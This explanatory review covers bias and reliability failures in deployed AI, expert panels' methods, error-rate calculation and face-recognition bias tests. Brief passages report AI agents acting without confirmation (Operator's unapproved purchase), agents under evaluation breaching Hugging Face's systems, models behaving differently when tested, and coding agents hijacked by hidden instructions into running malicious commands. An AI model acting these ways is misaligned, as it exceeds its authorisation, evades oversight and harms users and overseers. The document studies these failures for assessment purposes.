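# Bias and reliability failures in deployed AI systems: what expert assessments have found and how

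## What counts as a failure in a deployed AI system

Deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems can fail in two broad ways. A system may treat some people worse than others (bias), or it may not do what its developers or users intended (unreliability). For example, translation software may garble medical advice in less common languages, or a shopping assistant may spend money without permission. These failures matter more as more people use AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reported that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review written with guidance from over 100 experts, gives examples of harm that has already happened, including medical misdiagnoses and fabricated citations in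 legal briefs.

Published figures on how often AI fails are hard to compare, partly because their writers test different things and count different events as errors.

### The model and the deployed system

A model is a computer program that turns an input into a prediction, a classification or new content. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models combined with other components so that people can put them to practical use. The chatbot on an airline's website, for instance, contains a language model, the airline's instructions for it, perhaps a filter on its answers, and a connection to the booking database. A deployed system is the model in real use, together with its tools, settings, users and surroundings.

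The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI holds that evaluators must test the deployed system, not just the model. The clearest reason in its report comes from India, where AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The panel credits the result to combining the software with an existing care network, which made sure that patients got follow-up treatment. Without that network, more people would go blind even though the model would be just as accurate.

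How a system is used also matters, because the same factual error may do far more damage in one use than in another. The same general-purpose chatbot can shorten a doctor's paperwork and answer patients' questions about their symptoms, and reportedly one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. Tools also add weaknesses, including some that a test cannot expose if it gives the model nothing to read. The panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in the documentation and code that AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

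Scores on standard tests can also mislead. Developers may have accidentally trained a model on the published answers. Some models can also tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so they may behave differently in the laboratory than with users.

Other researchers have reached the panel's position through different arguments. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes how people credit or blame the model for results that come from the workflow, incentives or the way staff use the system. If a manager expects clerks to clear forty cases an hour, the clerks may approve every recommendation unread, and the resulting errors will look like the model's. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that many test methods copy the way developers train models and so leave out the variety of real users. Such tests can miss slow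 changes, such as people relying on a system more over time.

When a whole system does badly on a test, the result does not show which part failed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) favours whole-system evaluation but notes that tools can make the findings harder to interpret. The panel supports its rule by citing *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. For each set they used one scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, and they warn that a different scaffold could produce a different reliability profile. This supports the panel's rule because it means a result describes the model and scaffold together, not the model alone. The study is weaker support for including real users, because its customer-service test was a simulation. The sensible reading is that a whole-system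 test shows whether the system works, and tests of its parts help explain why it fails.

A further objection concerns human responsibility. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the panel for defining AI without mentioning the humans who develop and train it, but approves of one line in its report that names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. The panel's list of model, tools, environment and users has much the same gap. Somebody decided which tools an agent may use and whether it must ask before making a payment, and counting settings as part of the deployed system at least keeps those decisions in view.

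### Bias, reliability and autonomous error

Engineers, statisticians and lawyers all use "bias" differently. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, point out that some bias is necessary. Autocorrect is useful only because it favours "the" over "teh". Bias can also mean a statistical error that doesn't harm any particular group. For example, a model trained on readings from badly calibrated factory sensors will predict maintenance needs wrongly. Emory and Grossman reserve "discriminatory bias" for unfair or harmful treatment of protected groups, such as those defined by race or gender. The International Organization for Standardization defines bias more broadly and neutrally, as a systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others.

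In judging deployed systems, bias means a systematic difference in errors, decisions or content that disadvantages a group or favours a viewpoint. These two kinds of bias call for different evidence.

One kind of failure is unequal errors or decisions across groups of people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists machine translation errors in medical sentences in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, and it told patients that they had received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. English speakers with the same illness do not run this risk. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 summary of later work by the same panel, describes substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages.

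The other sense is skewed content. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for twenty short stories about engineers, and eighteen of the engineers are men. No single story contains a mistake. The skew appears only when someone compares the stories, so a person who reads one answer at a time will seldom notice it.

Reliability is the extent to which a system does what its developer or user intends, each time and under changed conditions. The definition includes changed conditions because deployed systems often face conditions nobody designed them for. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues ties reliability more narrowly to "the conditions for which it was designed", so a failure outside those conditions would not count as unreliability. In an everyday example of unreliability from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer-service agent handles "cancel my subscription" correctly but fails on "end my plan".

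Two AI assistants can have the same average accuracy but differ in reliability. If one always succeeds on the same fifty jobs out of a hundred and fails on the rest, while the other has an even chance of succeeding on any job, a user can learn which jobs to give the first but not the second. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy. They test whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how bad its failures are.

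An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction. An autonomous error is a harmful or unwanted action that an agent takes without a person approving that step. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case from 2025 in which OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post journalist without asking for confirmation, as it should have. Nobody had a chance to catch the mistake before the money was spent, which distinguishes the case from an ordinary wrong answer.

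For the same reason, how reliable a system needs to be depends on how people use it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a good assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. If no one reviews the agent's work, all of its failures take effect.

### Five categories of reliability failure

Bengio and colleagues sort the documented reliability failures of general-purpose AI into five categories.

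| Category | What goes wrong | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The system presents false or invented information as fact | A legal brief cites a precedent that does not exist |
| Basic reasoning failure | The system gets a simple inference or calculation wrong | A model fails to infer a basic causal relationship |
| Failure on unfamiliar inputs ("out-of-distribution failure") | The system meets something unlike the data it learned from | A model misclassifies an image because the background lighting has changed |
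| Tool-use failure | An agent uses a tool wrongly or loses track of its work | An agent sends a user's private image to a third-party tool |
| Multi-agent failure | Several agents miscoordinate or come into conflict | Agents mismanage a shared resource because each one's incentives conflict with the common good |

Any AI system can have the failures in the top three rows, while only agents can have tool-use and multi-agent failures. The evidence for these failures is uneven. Invented precedents have appeared in court, but Bengio and colleagues say that empirical evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems remains limited. They expect the risk to grow as multi-agent systems spread, because one agent's error can pass to the next and agents built on the same model may fail together.

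Examples of failure also become outdated, so bad arithmetic from an older model is poor evidence about a current one. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that many kinds of failure, including hallucination, had become less likely over the previous year, though systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks. Reasoning has improved especially fast. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

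The categories overlap, so careful people can count the same failures differently. Suppose an airline's AI agent invents a refund policy and then pays a refund under it. The invention is a hallucination and the payment is an autonomous error, so one person could record a single failure while another records two.

Bias has no row of its own because the 2026 report covers risks at the frontier of AI capabilities; the 2025 edition did address bias. Even so, Bengio and colleagues include medical information that was both inaccurate and biased among their examples of hallucination. They treat deliberate attacks separately, since in those cases somebody set out to make the system fail.

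### Turning errors into rates

For the many deployed systems that sort people or things into two groups, a small table holds nearly everything an assessor needs. An imaginary fraud detector, for example, might check 1,000 people, of whom 40 have committed fraud and 960 are honest.

| | Committed fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

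The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the detector wrongly flags: 48 ÷ 960, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of fraudsters whom it misses: 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. The share of flags that are correct is 32 ÷ 80, or 40%. Most of the people flagged are therefore honest, even though the detector wrongly flags only one honest person in twenty. This happens because honest people outnumber fraudsters by 24 to 1, so 5% of the honest people (48) is more than 80% of the fraudsters (32).

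The share of correct flags therefore depends on how common fraud is where an agency uses the detector. If 200 of the 1,000 people had committed fraud and both error rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 160 fraudsters and wrongly flag 40 honest people, so 80% of its flags would be correct. Accuracy is an even worse guide. The detector in the table classifies 944 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 94.4%, but a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 960 correctly.

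Splitting the same table by group can reveal bias. Suppose the honest people belong to two groups of 480, and 36 of the 48 wrong flags are in one group and 12 in the other. The false positive rates are then 7.5% and 2.5%, so an honest member of the first group is three times as likely to face an investigation. This difference isn't visible in the overall rate of 5%.

All of these figures depend on the ground truth, the answer that assessors take as correct. If fraud investigators look only at the people the detector flagged, they never find the eight it missed, and nobody can compute the false negative rate. Human labels can also be wrong. Emory and Grossman describe junior lawyers who sort batches of documents that are almost all irrelevant to a case and consistently mark some as relevant, because finding nothing feels like not doing the job. Test designers make mistakes too. Rabanser and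 colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their tests after other researchers found faults in them, such as wrong answers in the key. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher without the faulty tasks.

For systems that do not sort things into two groups, the general measure is the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as the number of queries, patients or miles. Twelve harmful answers in 4,000 queries is a rate of 0.3%, while twelve in 400,000 is 0.003%. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Few AI systems have exposure counts nearly as good as aviation's, and estimating a failure rate from real use is itself hard.

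The same number of errors can look small or large depending on the denominator. The fraud detector's 48 wrong flags are 4.8% of all checks, 5% of the honest people checked and 60% of all flags. An agency that wants to praise its detector has reason to quote the first figure, and a lawyer for the people flagged has reason to quote the last.

### Four forms of expert assessment

An expert assessment is a judgement of an AI system by qualified people, and it takes four main forms. A panel can review the published research and set out what it supports. Subject experts can grade a system's answers, as a doctor might grade a chatbot's medical advice. An auditor can use a system's records, such as the people a detector flagged and what investigators later found, to work out the error rates for each group. Experts can also reconstruct a single failure and look for its causes.

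The forms of assessment produce different kinds of knowledge. Marking and auditing can yield a failure rate because the assessor sees successes as well as failures. Marking is slow, however, and *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) treats human judgement as essential while calling for automated methods to cover the full range of what systems can do. A review can be only as good as the studies available to the panel.

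An investigation of a single failure can't show how often such failures happen, because it leaves out the uses that went well, but it can change what experts think is possible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's assessment of a failure in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system outside the laboratory. Panel member Qinghua Lu called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it.

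## How expert panels reach their findings

Most expert panels on AI run no experiments, so their findings depend on which studies the members read and how they agree on a text. Two international panels cover AI broadly. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The patient-safety organization ECRI ranks hazards only in health care, and it also runs tests.

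### From nomination to final text

An open call for members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) bars UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

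The Safety Report describes a writing team of over 30 people, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a separate Expert Advisory Panel that comments on the text but does not write it. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated the panel's members.

The UN General Assembly asked its panel to synthesize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and to inform policy without prescribing it. That scope is so broad that the members must choose what to emphasize. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that the UN panel could take up broader concerns such as fairness.

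The 2026 Safety Report took much longer to produce than the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Planning for the Safety Report began in February 2025, a year before publication. The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

The Safety Report also had more outside review than the UN panel's preliminary report. Subject specialists read early drafts, then the advisory panel, senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society read a combined draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make systems that the report assesses. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, but it described its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation, so it expected much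 of the outside comment to come after publication.

The panels also differ in who decides the final text. The Safety Report's writers decide which comments to use. Bengio has ultimate responsibility, and the advisory panel gives only technical feedback. The UN panel's members decide together. They call their text a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that no UN body reviews or approves the findings. A conclusion in the Safety Report is therefore the writers' judgement after hearing objections, while a conclusion in the UN report is one that most of the panel's 40 members could accept.

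Governments could have had more control over the findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point to the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) set out a middle course, in which an Advisory Council could amend the wording and approve the final report by a two-thirds majority. The General Assembly created no such council. Its panel can publish findings that governments dislike, but governments may also find it easier to ignore findings they never agreed to.

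### What the panels concluded

The first Safety Report, published in January 2025, had a separate section on bias. It concluded that general-purpose AI can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm. The report found bias by race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion, among other characteristics. The results included stereotyping, unfair distribution of resources and neglect of some groups' views. Developers had better methods for reducing bias than before, but using them could reduce accuracy or privacy.

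The 2026 edition no longer covered bias but still covered reliability. Bengio and colleagues found that systems had generally become more reliable, but that no existing method made them reliable enough for critical uses. They also found that performance was "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system that does well on hard questions will also do well on easy ones.

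The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned above all that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also found growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems can contribute to unjust and discriminatory outcomes. It added that these harms often fall on children, women and racial minorities.

The panel's cautious wording, "can contribute", reflects the three papers it cites for the finding. Raghavan and colleagues (2020) evaluated claims and practices for reducing bias in hiring algorithms. Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun (2025) studied whether explanations of a system's decisions are a reliable way to detect discrimination, and Zollo and colleagues (2025) studied how to test generative AI for it. All three papers are about preventing or detecting discrimination rather than measuring how often it happens, so they support the finding as worded but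 don't show how large the problem is.

The panel's work on the Tigrinya language shows more clearly how a study becomes a finding. Nigatu and colleagues (2025) examined machine translation for health care in languages with little digital text. The panel took three mistranslations from their paper, including the one that turned antibiotics into insecticides, and called such errors potentially life-threatening. It also cited a review of language software for African health care. It then concluded that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless people have adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned. The three examples show that dangerous errors occur but not how often, and the conclusion covers far more than one language.

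The panel also found that the evidence comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Economic studies, for instance, focus mostly on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and the panel warns that policy based on these studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The same gap affects what researchers can learn about bias. If researchers publish fifty studies of a chatbot's errors in English and one in Tigrinya, they will probably document more errors in English, even if the chatbot is much worse in Tigrinya.

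Agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, so a point they both make should often count only once. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report, including for its claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

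Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may lock in rules that don't work, but those that wait may be too late to prevent harm. The UN panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and one of its answers is to keep measuring systems after release. The dilemma is most serious for new systems such as AI agents, which have little history, and is a weaker reason to delay rules for older ones. An agency that has used a fraud detector for five years has records of whom the detector flagged, so if outsiders don't know the detector's error rates, the likely obstacle is access to those records.

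### How ECRI ranks hazards in health care

ECRI publishes an annual list of ten technology hazards that it thinks hospitals, manufacturers and others should deal with first. Its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) ranks the misuse of AI chatbots in health care first.

ECRI's engineers, clinicians and analysts nominate the topics. They draw on incident investigations, laboratory tests, visits to hospitals, published studies and conversations with staff and suppliers, as well as thousands of problem reports. Experts from across the organization and some outside advisers then choose ten topics by weighing factors such as these:

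| Factor | What ECRI asks |
|---|---|
| Severity | Could the hazard cause serious injury or death? |
| Frequency | How likely is it, and does it happen often? |
| Breadth | Could it affect many facilities or many people? |
| Insidiousness | Is it hard to notice before it leads to other errors? |
| Public profile | Is it likely to attract publicity or regulators' attention? |
| Preventability | Can people do something practical about it now? |

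Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, but any one of the other factors can be enough to include it. A hazard can therefore make the list partly because it is in the news. ECRI states that its topics are not necessarily the most frequent problems or the ones with the worst consequences. Connecting a syringe or tube to the wrong patient line, a mistake that has killed people, is fifth on the 2026 list. Chatbots rank higher because ECRI's experts think they need more attention now, so the ranking does not show that they injure more patients.

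The evidence on chatbots includes ECRI's own tests. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a test in which ECRI asked whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. One chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. Other chatbots suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests or invented body parts. The public brief does not give the number of questions asked or the share that the chatbots got wrong, so these examples cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

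The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI deliberately tested common general-purpose chatbots and left out those designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health. That was reasonable, since patients and clinicians use the general-purpose ones, but the results don't show how the specialized products perform.

AI also came first the year before, when ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* named a wider category, AI-enabled health technologies, and warned that models can perpetuate bias against underrepresented communities. ECRI repeated the warning about bias in 2026. It based the warning on the models' training data in both years, and its announcements report no test that compared answers across patient groups.

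### Published studies, delays and developers' data

ECRI can test a chatbot itself, but a review panel has to wait for other people's studies. The UN panel gives seven examples of questions it cannot yet answer confidently, including AI's effects on jobs and the environment. The list does not include how often systems in use discriminate or make mistakes, although the report has no overall figure for either.

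Waiting for studies also means that the evidence is partly out of date when a panel publishes it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, a year-old result understates the current length by a factor of 3.3 to 8. An old failure rate is harder to correct, because a newer model will probably make fewer mistakes on the same task, but people may also trust it with harder tasks.

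The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reduces the delay by citing many preprints, which researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them, and by issuing short thematic briefs between annual reports. Its first brief, published on September 21, 2026, covered the breach of Hugging Face's systems that summer. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

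Publishing quickly leaves less time for review. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The UN's AI panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version". The climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each assessment, and the biodiversity panel takes three. Those cycles allow extensive review, but most of the AI models in a six-year-old study would no longer be in use.

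Panels' dependence on developers is harder to fix. The UN panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests. If a company runs ten tests of its chatbot and publishes only the seven that went well, a panel could summarize those seven fairly and still conclude that the chatbot is safer than it is.

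Assessors also need usage figures to calculate a failure rate, but often only the developer has them. To show how many people ask ChatGPT about their health, ECRI quoted OpenAI's figure of more than 40 million a day. The UN panel notes that no provider publishes user numbers that can be compared across platforms. When people download a model and run it themselves, even the developer may not know how much it is used.

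Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University argue that the UN panel is inconsistent because it warns against letting developers assess themselves but bases its own claims about AI's capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The criticism fits the panel's account of how Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws, which relies partly on an announcement by Anthropic, better than its figures on the length of software tasks, which come from METR, an outside evaluator. A panel could mark which results come from the company that sells the system.

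### Objections to the UN panel

Salvaggio argues, by comparing it with older definitions, that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out human responsibility. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Salvaggio shows that the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023 and that EU lawmakers restored the second in 2024. The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio worries that policymakers who rely on the report will overlook the people who build these systems.

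Other passages in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly answer this objection. The panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and it described AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". Its finding on discrimination also concerns systems that are "poorly designed or tested", and people do that designing and testing. The objection therefore applies to the definition but not to the whole report. The definition still matters because lawmakers borrow definitions, as the EU did from the OECD.

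Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel hides disagreement. Its mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the critics found a "smoothed" consensus and no published rule for deciding what counts as one. They want the panel to present competing views and state how strong the evidence is for each. The panel does sometimes report conflicting studies, such as American data showing job losses among young workers and Danish data showing almost no effect. But it does not report how its own members divided, so a reader can't tell whether all 40 supported a sentence about bias or only a narrow majority did. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested including notes of dissenting opinions, which would help show these divisions.

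The most serious objection concerns conflicts of interest. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology firms. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel has not published the amounts and conditions of the donations or each member's interests. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, went further, reporting that the panel had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

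The UN's defence is that it has rules on conflicts of interest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. There is also a practical argument for including industry researchers, because much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies, and the four industry researchers cannot outvote the other 36 members.

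These replies don't fully answer the criticism, because members can disclose their interests to the UN without the public seeing them. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommend that the UN panel publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules for when a member must step aside. Without either, an outsider can't check whether a member helped to write a passage about an employer's own products.

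## Face recognition and error rates that differ by group

Face recognition is the clearest case of measured bias in deployed AI. Testers who photograph volunteers know who is in each picture, so they can count the wrong matches for each group. The national measurement institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom both run such tests.

### From photograph to candidate list

A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes face recognition in three steps. The software finds the face in a photograph, turns its features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares that template with another to calculate a similarity score. Two photographs of the same person should score higher than photographs of two different people, but two sisters photographed in good light may get a higher score than two pictures of one man taken twenty years apart.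 Whoever runs the system therefore has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match.

One-to-one verification compares one photograph with another, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against their passport photograph. A search compares a photograph with every picture in a database and returns a list of candidates ranked by score, highest first.

A search has many more chances to go wrong than a check at a passport gate, because it compares a face with every picture in the database. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a passport gate will wrongly accept one impostor in a million. For a search of N pictures, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. That is 0.1% for a watchlist of 1,000 pictures and 16% for a database of 180,000, and a wrong match is practically certain with 19 million. Some search software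 does more than make separate comparisons, so the formula does not fit every product and testers have to measure searches directly.

In a search, a false positive occurs when the software returns a match for someone who is not in the database, and a false negative occurs when it fails to find someone who is. If police run 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces one false lead, and a rate of 5% produces 50.

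A false lead usually endangers an innocent person in the database who looks like the person in the submitted photograph. The two are usually of the same ethnic group and sex. If the error rate is 0.1% for one group and 5% for another, members of the second group who have a picture on file bear far more of the risk. A false lead can end in a wrongful arrest, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine such arrests in the United States up to March 2026.

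### How one threshold produces unequal errors

Raising the threshold for a match removes false leads but also loses some correct matches. The figures below come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the software British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database.

| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate |
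|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

As the threshold falls, the system produces more and more false leads for each additional person it finds. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more people in every 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, but adds 299 false leads to every 1,000 searches for people who are not.

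A single threshold can still produce different error rates for different groups, because the software may give strangers from one group higher scores than strangers from another. The threshold is then looser in practice for the first group. In the test, the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% at a threshold of 0.80. The rate for white women was 3.2% at 0.75 and 14.9% at 0.70, so they would face the same risk only at a threshold below 0.75.

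Police could in principle set a different threshold for each group. This could equalize the false positive rates but leave the false negative rates unequal. The same conflict between fairness measures affects the risk scores used to decide whom to investigate.

### NIST's tests since 2019

The best-known evidence on group differences is a study that NIST, the US standards institute, published in December 2019. NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from State Department, Department of Homeland Security and FBI databases. The records gave each person's age and sex, and either race or country of birth. Only a few earlier studies had examined demographic effects in one-to-one matching, and none had examined them in searches.

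Most of the algorithms wrongly matched Black women 10 to 100 times as often as white men, according to a summary by the campaign site Privacy SOS. Error rates were also higher for people from East Asia, West and East Africa and the Caribbean.

Defenders of the technology replied that critics should not judge it by the average algorithm. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, pointed out that NIST had found "undetectable" differences in false positives for some highly accurate search algorithms, and that most algorithms missed Black men less often than white men. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell these products, counted six suppliers with undetectable differences. This is compatible with the critics' figures, which, like NIST's, showed large gaps in most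 algorithms. Because a few algorithms did not have large gaps, a police force needed to know which one it had bought.

The 2019 results are out of date because developers have replaced many of the algorithms. NIST still tests new ones, and last updated the tables in *FRTE Demographics* in March 2025. For false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to allow three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. It then compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. These comparisons are harder because a young Kenyan woman looks more like another young Kenyan woman than like an elderly Polish man. For each algorithm, the tables give the false match rates of the best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

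NIST currently traces the two kinds of error to different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, too much light can over-expose fair skin, and a fixed camera may photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because some people's faces are anatomically similar. False positives can be more common in one group if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group. A police force can therefore reduce false negatives with better cameras, but it needs a stricter threshold or a better algorithm to remove a gap in false positives.

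In slides with data up to 2026, Grother, a NIST scientist, reported "broad durable gains" in the accuracy of face recognition algorithms. He also listed the use of legacy algorithms as a risk, because an agency that keeps old software gets none of the improvement.

### The test of the Police National Database

British police have used software from several companies. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) first tested a product by NEC for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that the forces already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, but wanted to know how it would perform in police work. According to POST, the laboratory's analysis found a substantial improvement on earlier years and no difference in performance between population groups.

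The 2025 report covers an algorithm by another company, Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly adults from agencies for actors and extras, and some police cadets under 18. The volunteers posed for custody-style portraits and took selfies, and staff photographed them indoors and outdoors. The laboratory added their portraits to a database of about 180,000 real custody pictures, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

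With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The groups differed only once the laboratory applied a threshold. The next table gives false positives at a threshold of 0.80 and false negatives at 0.90, because each kind of error is too rare at the other threshold to compare groups well.

| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | False negative rate at 0.90 |
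|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |

Black women had by far the most false positives. Black men had almost none, but the software missed them more often than any other group. The combined false positive rate for Black people, 5.5% at 0.80, hides this difference. The false positive rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

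Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women at certain settings. The gap is real, but the multiple is imprecise. The rate for white women is so low that a single false match could account for it. The rate for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

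The laboratory also asked who would appear on candidate lists if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. It used a threshold of 0.70 and looked at the top candidate in searches for people who were not in the database. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the wrong candidates, and Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the wrong candidates. White men were still the largest group of wrong candidates because police would search for them most. The laboratory concluded that whom police search for can affect the result more than the algorithm's bias does.

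### What the police and the Home Office did

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had early results more than a year before it published the report. Wilding and Boffey found from police documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. At that threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

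The drop doesn't show how many useful matches the police lost in exchange for fairer results. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. The much larger drop in real use could mean that many of the earlier matches were false, or that police photographs are worse than the laboratory's, so correct matches get lower scores. Finding out would require checking who the people in the photographs were.

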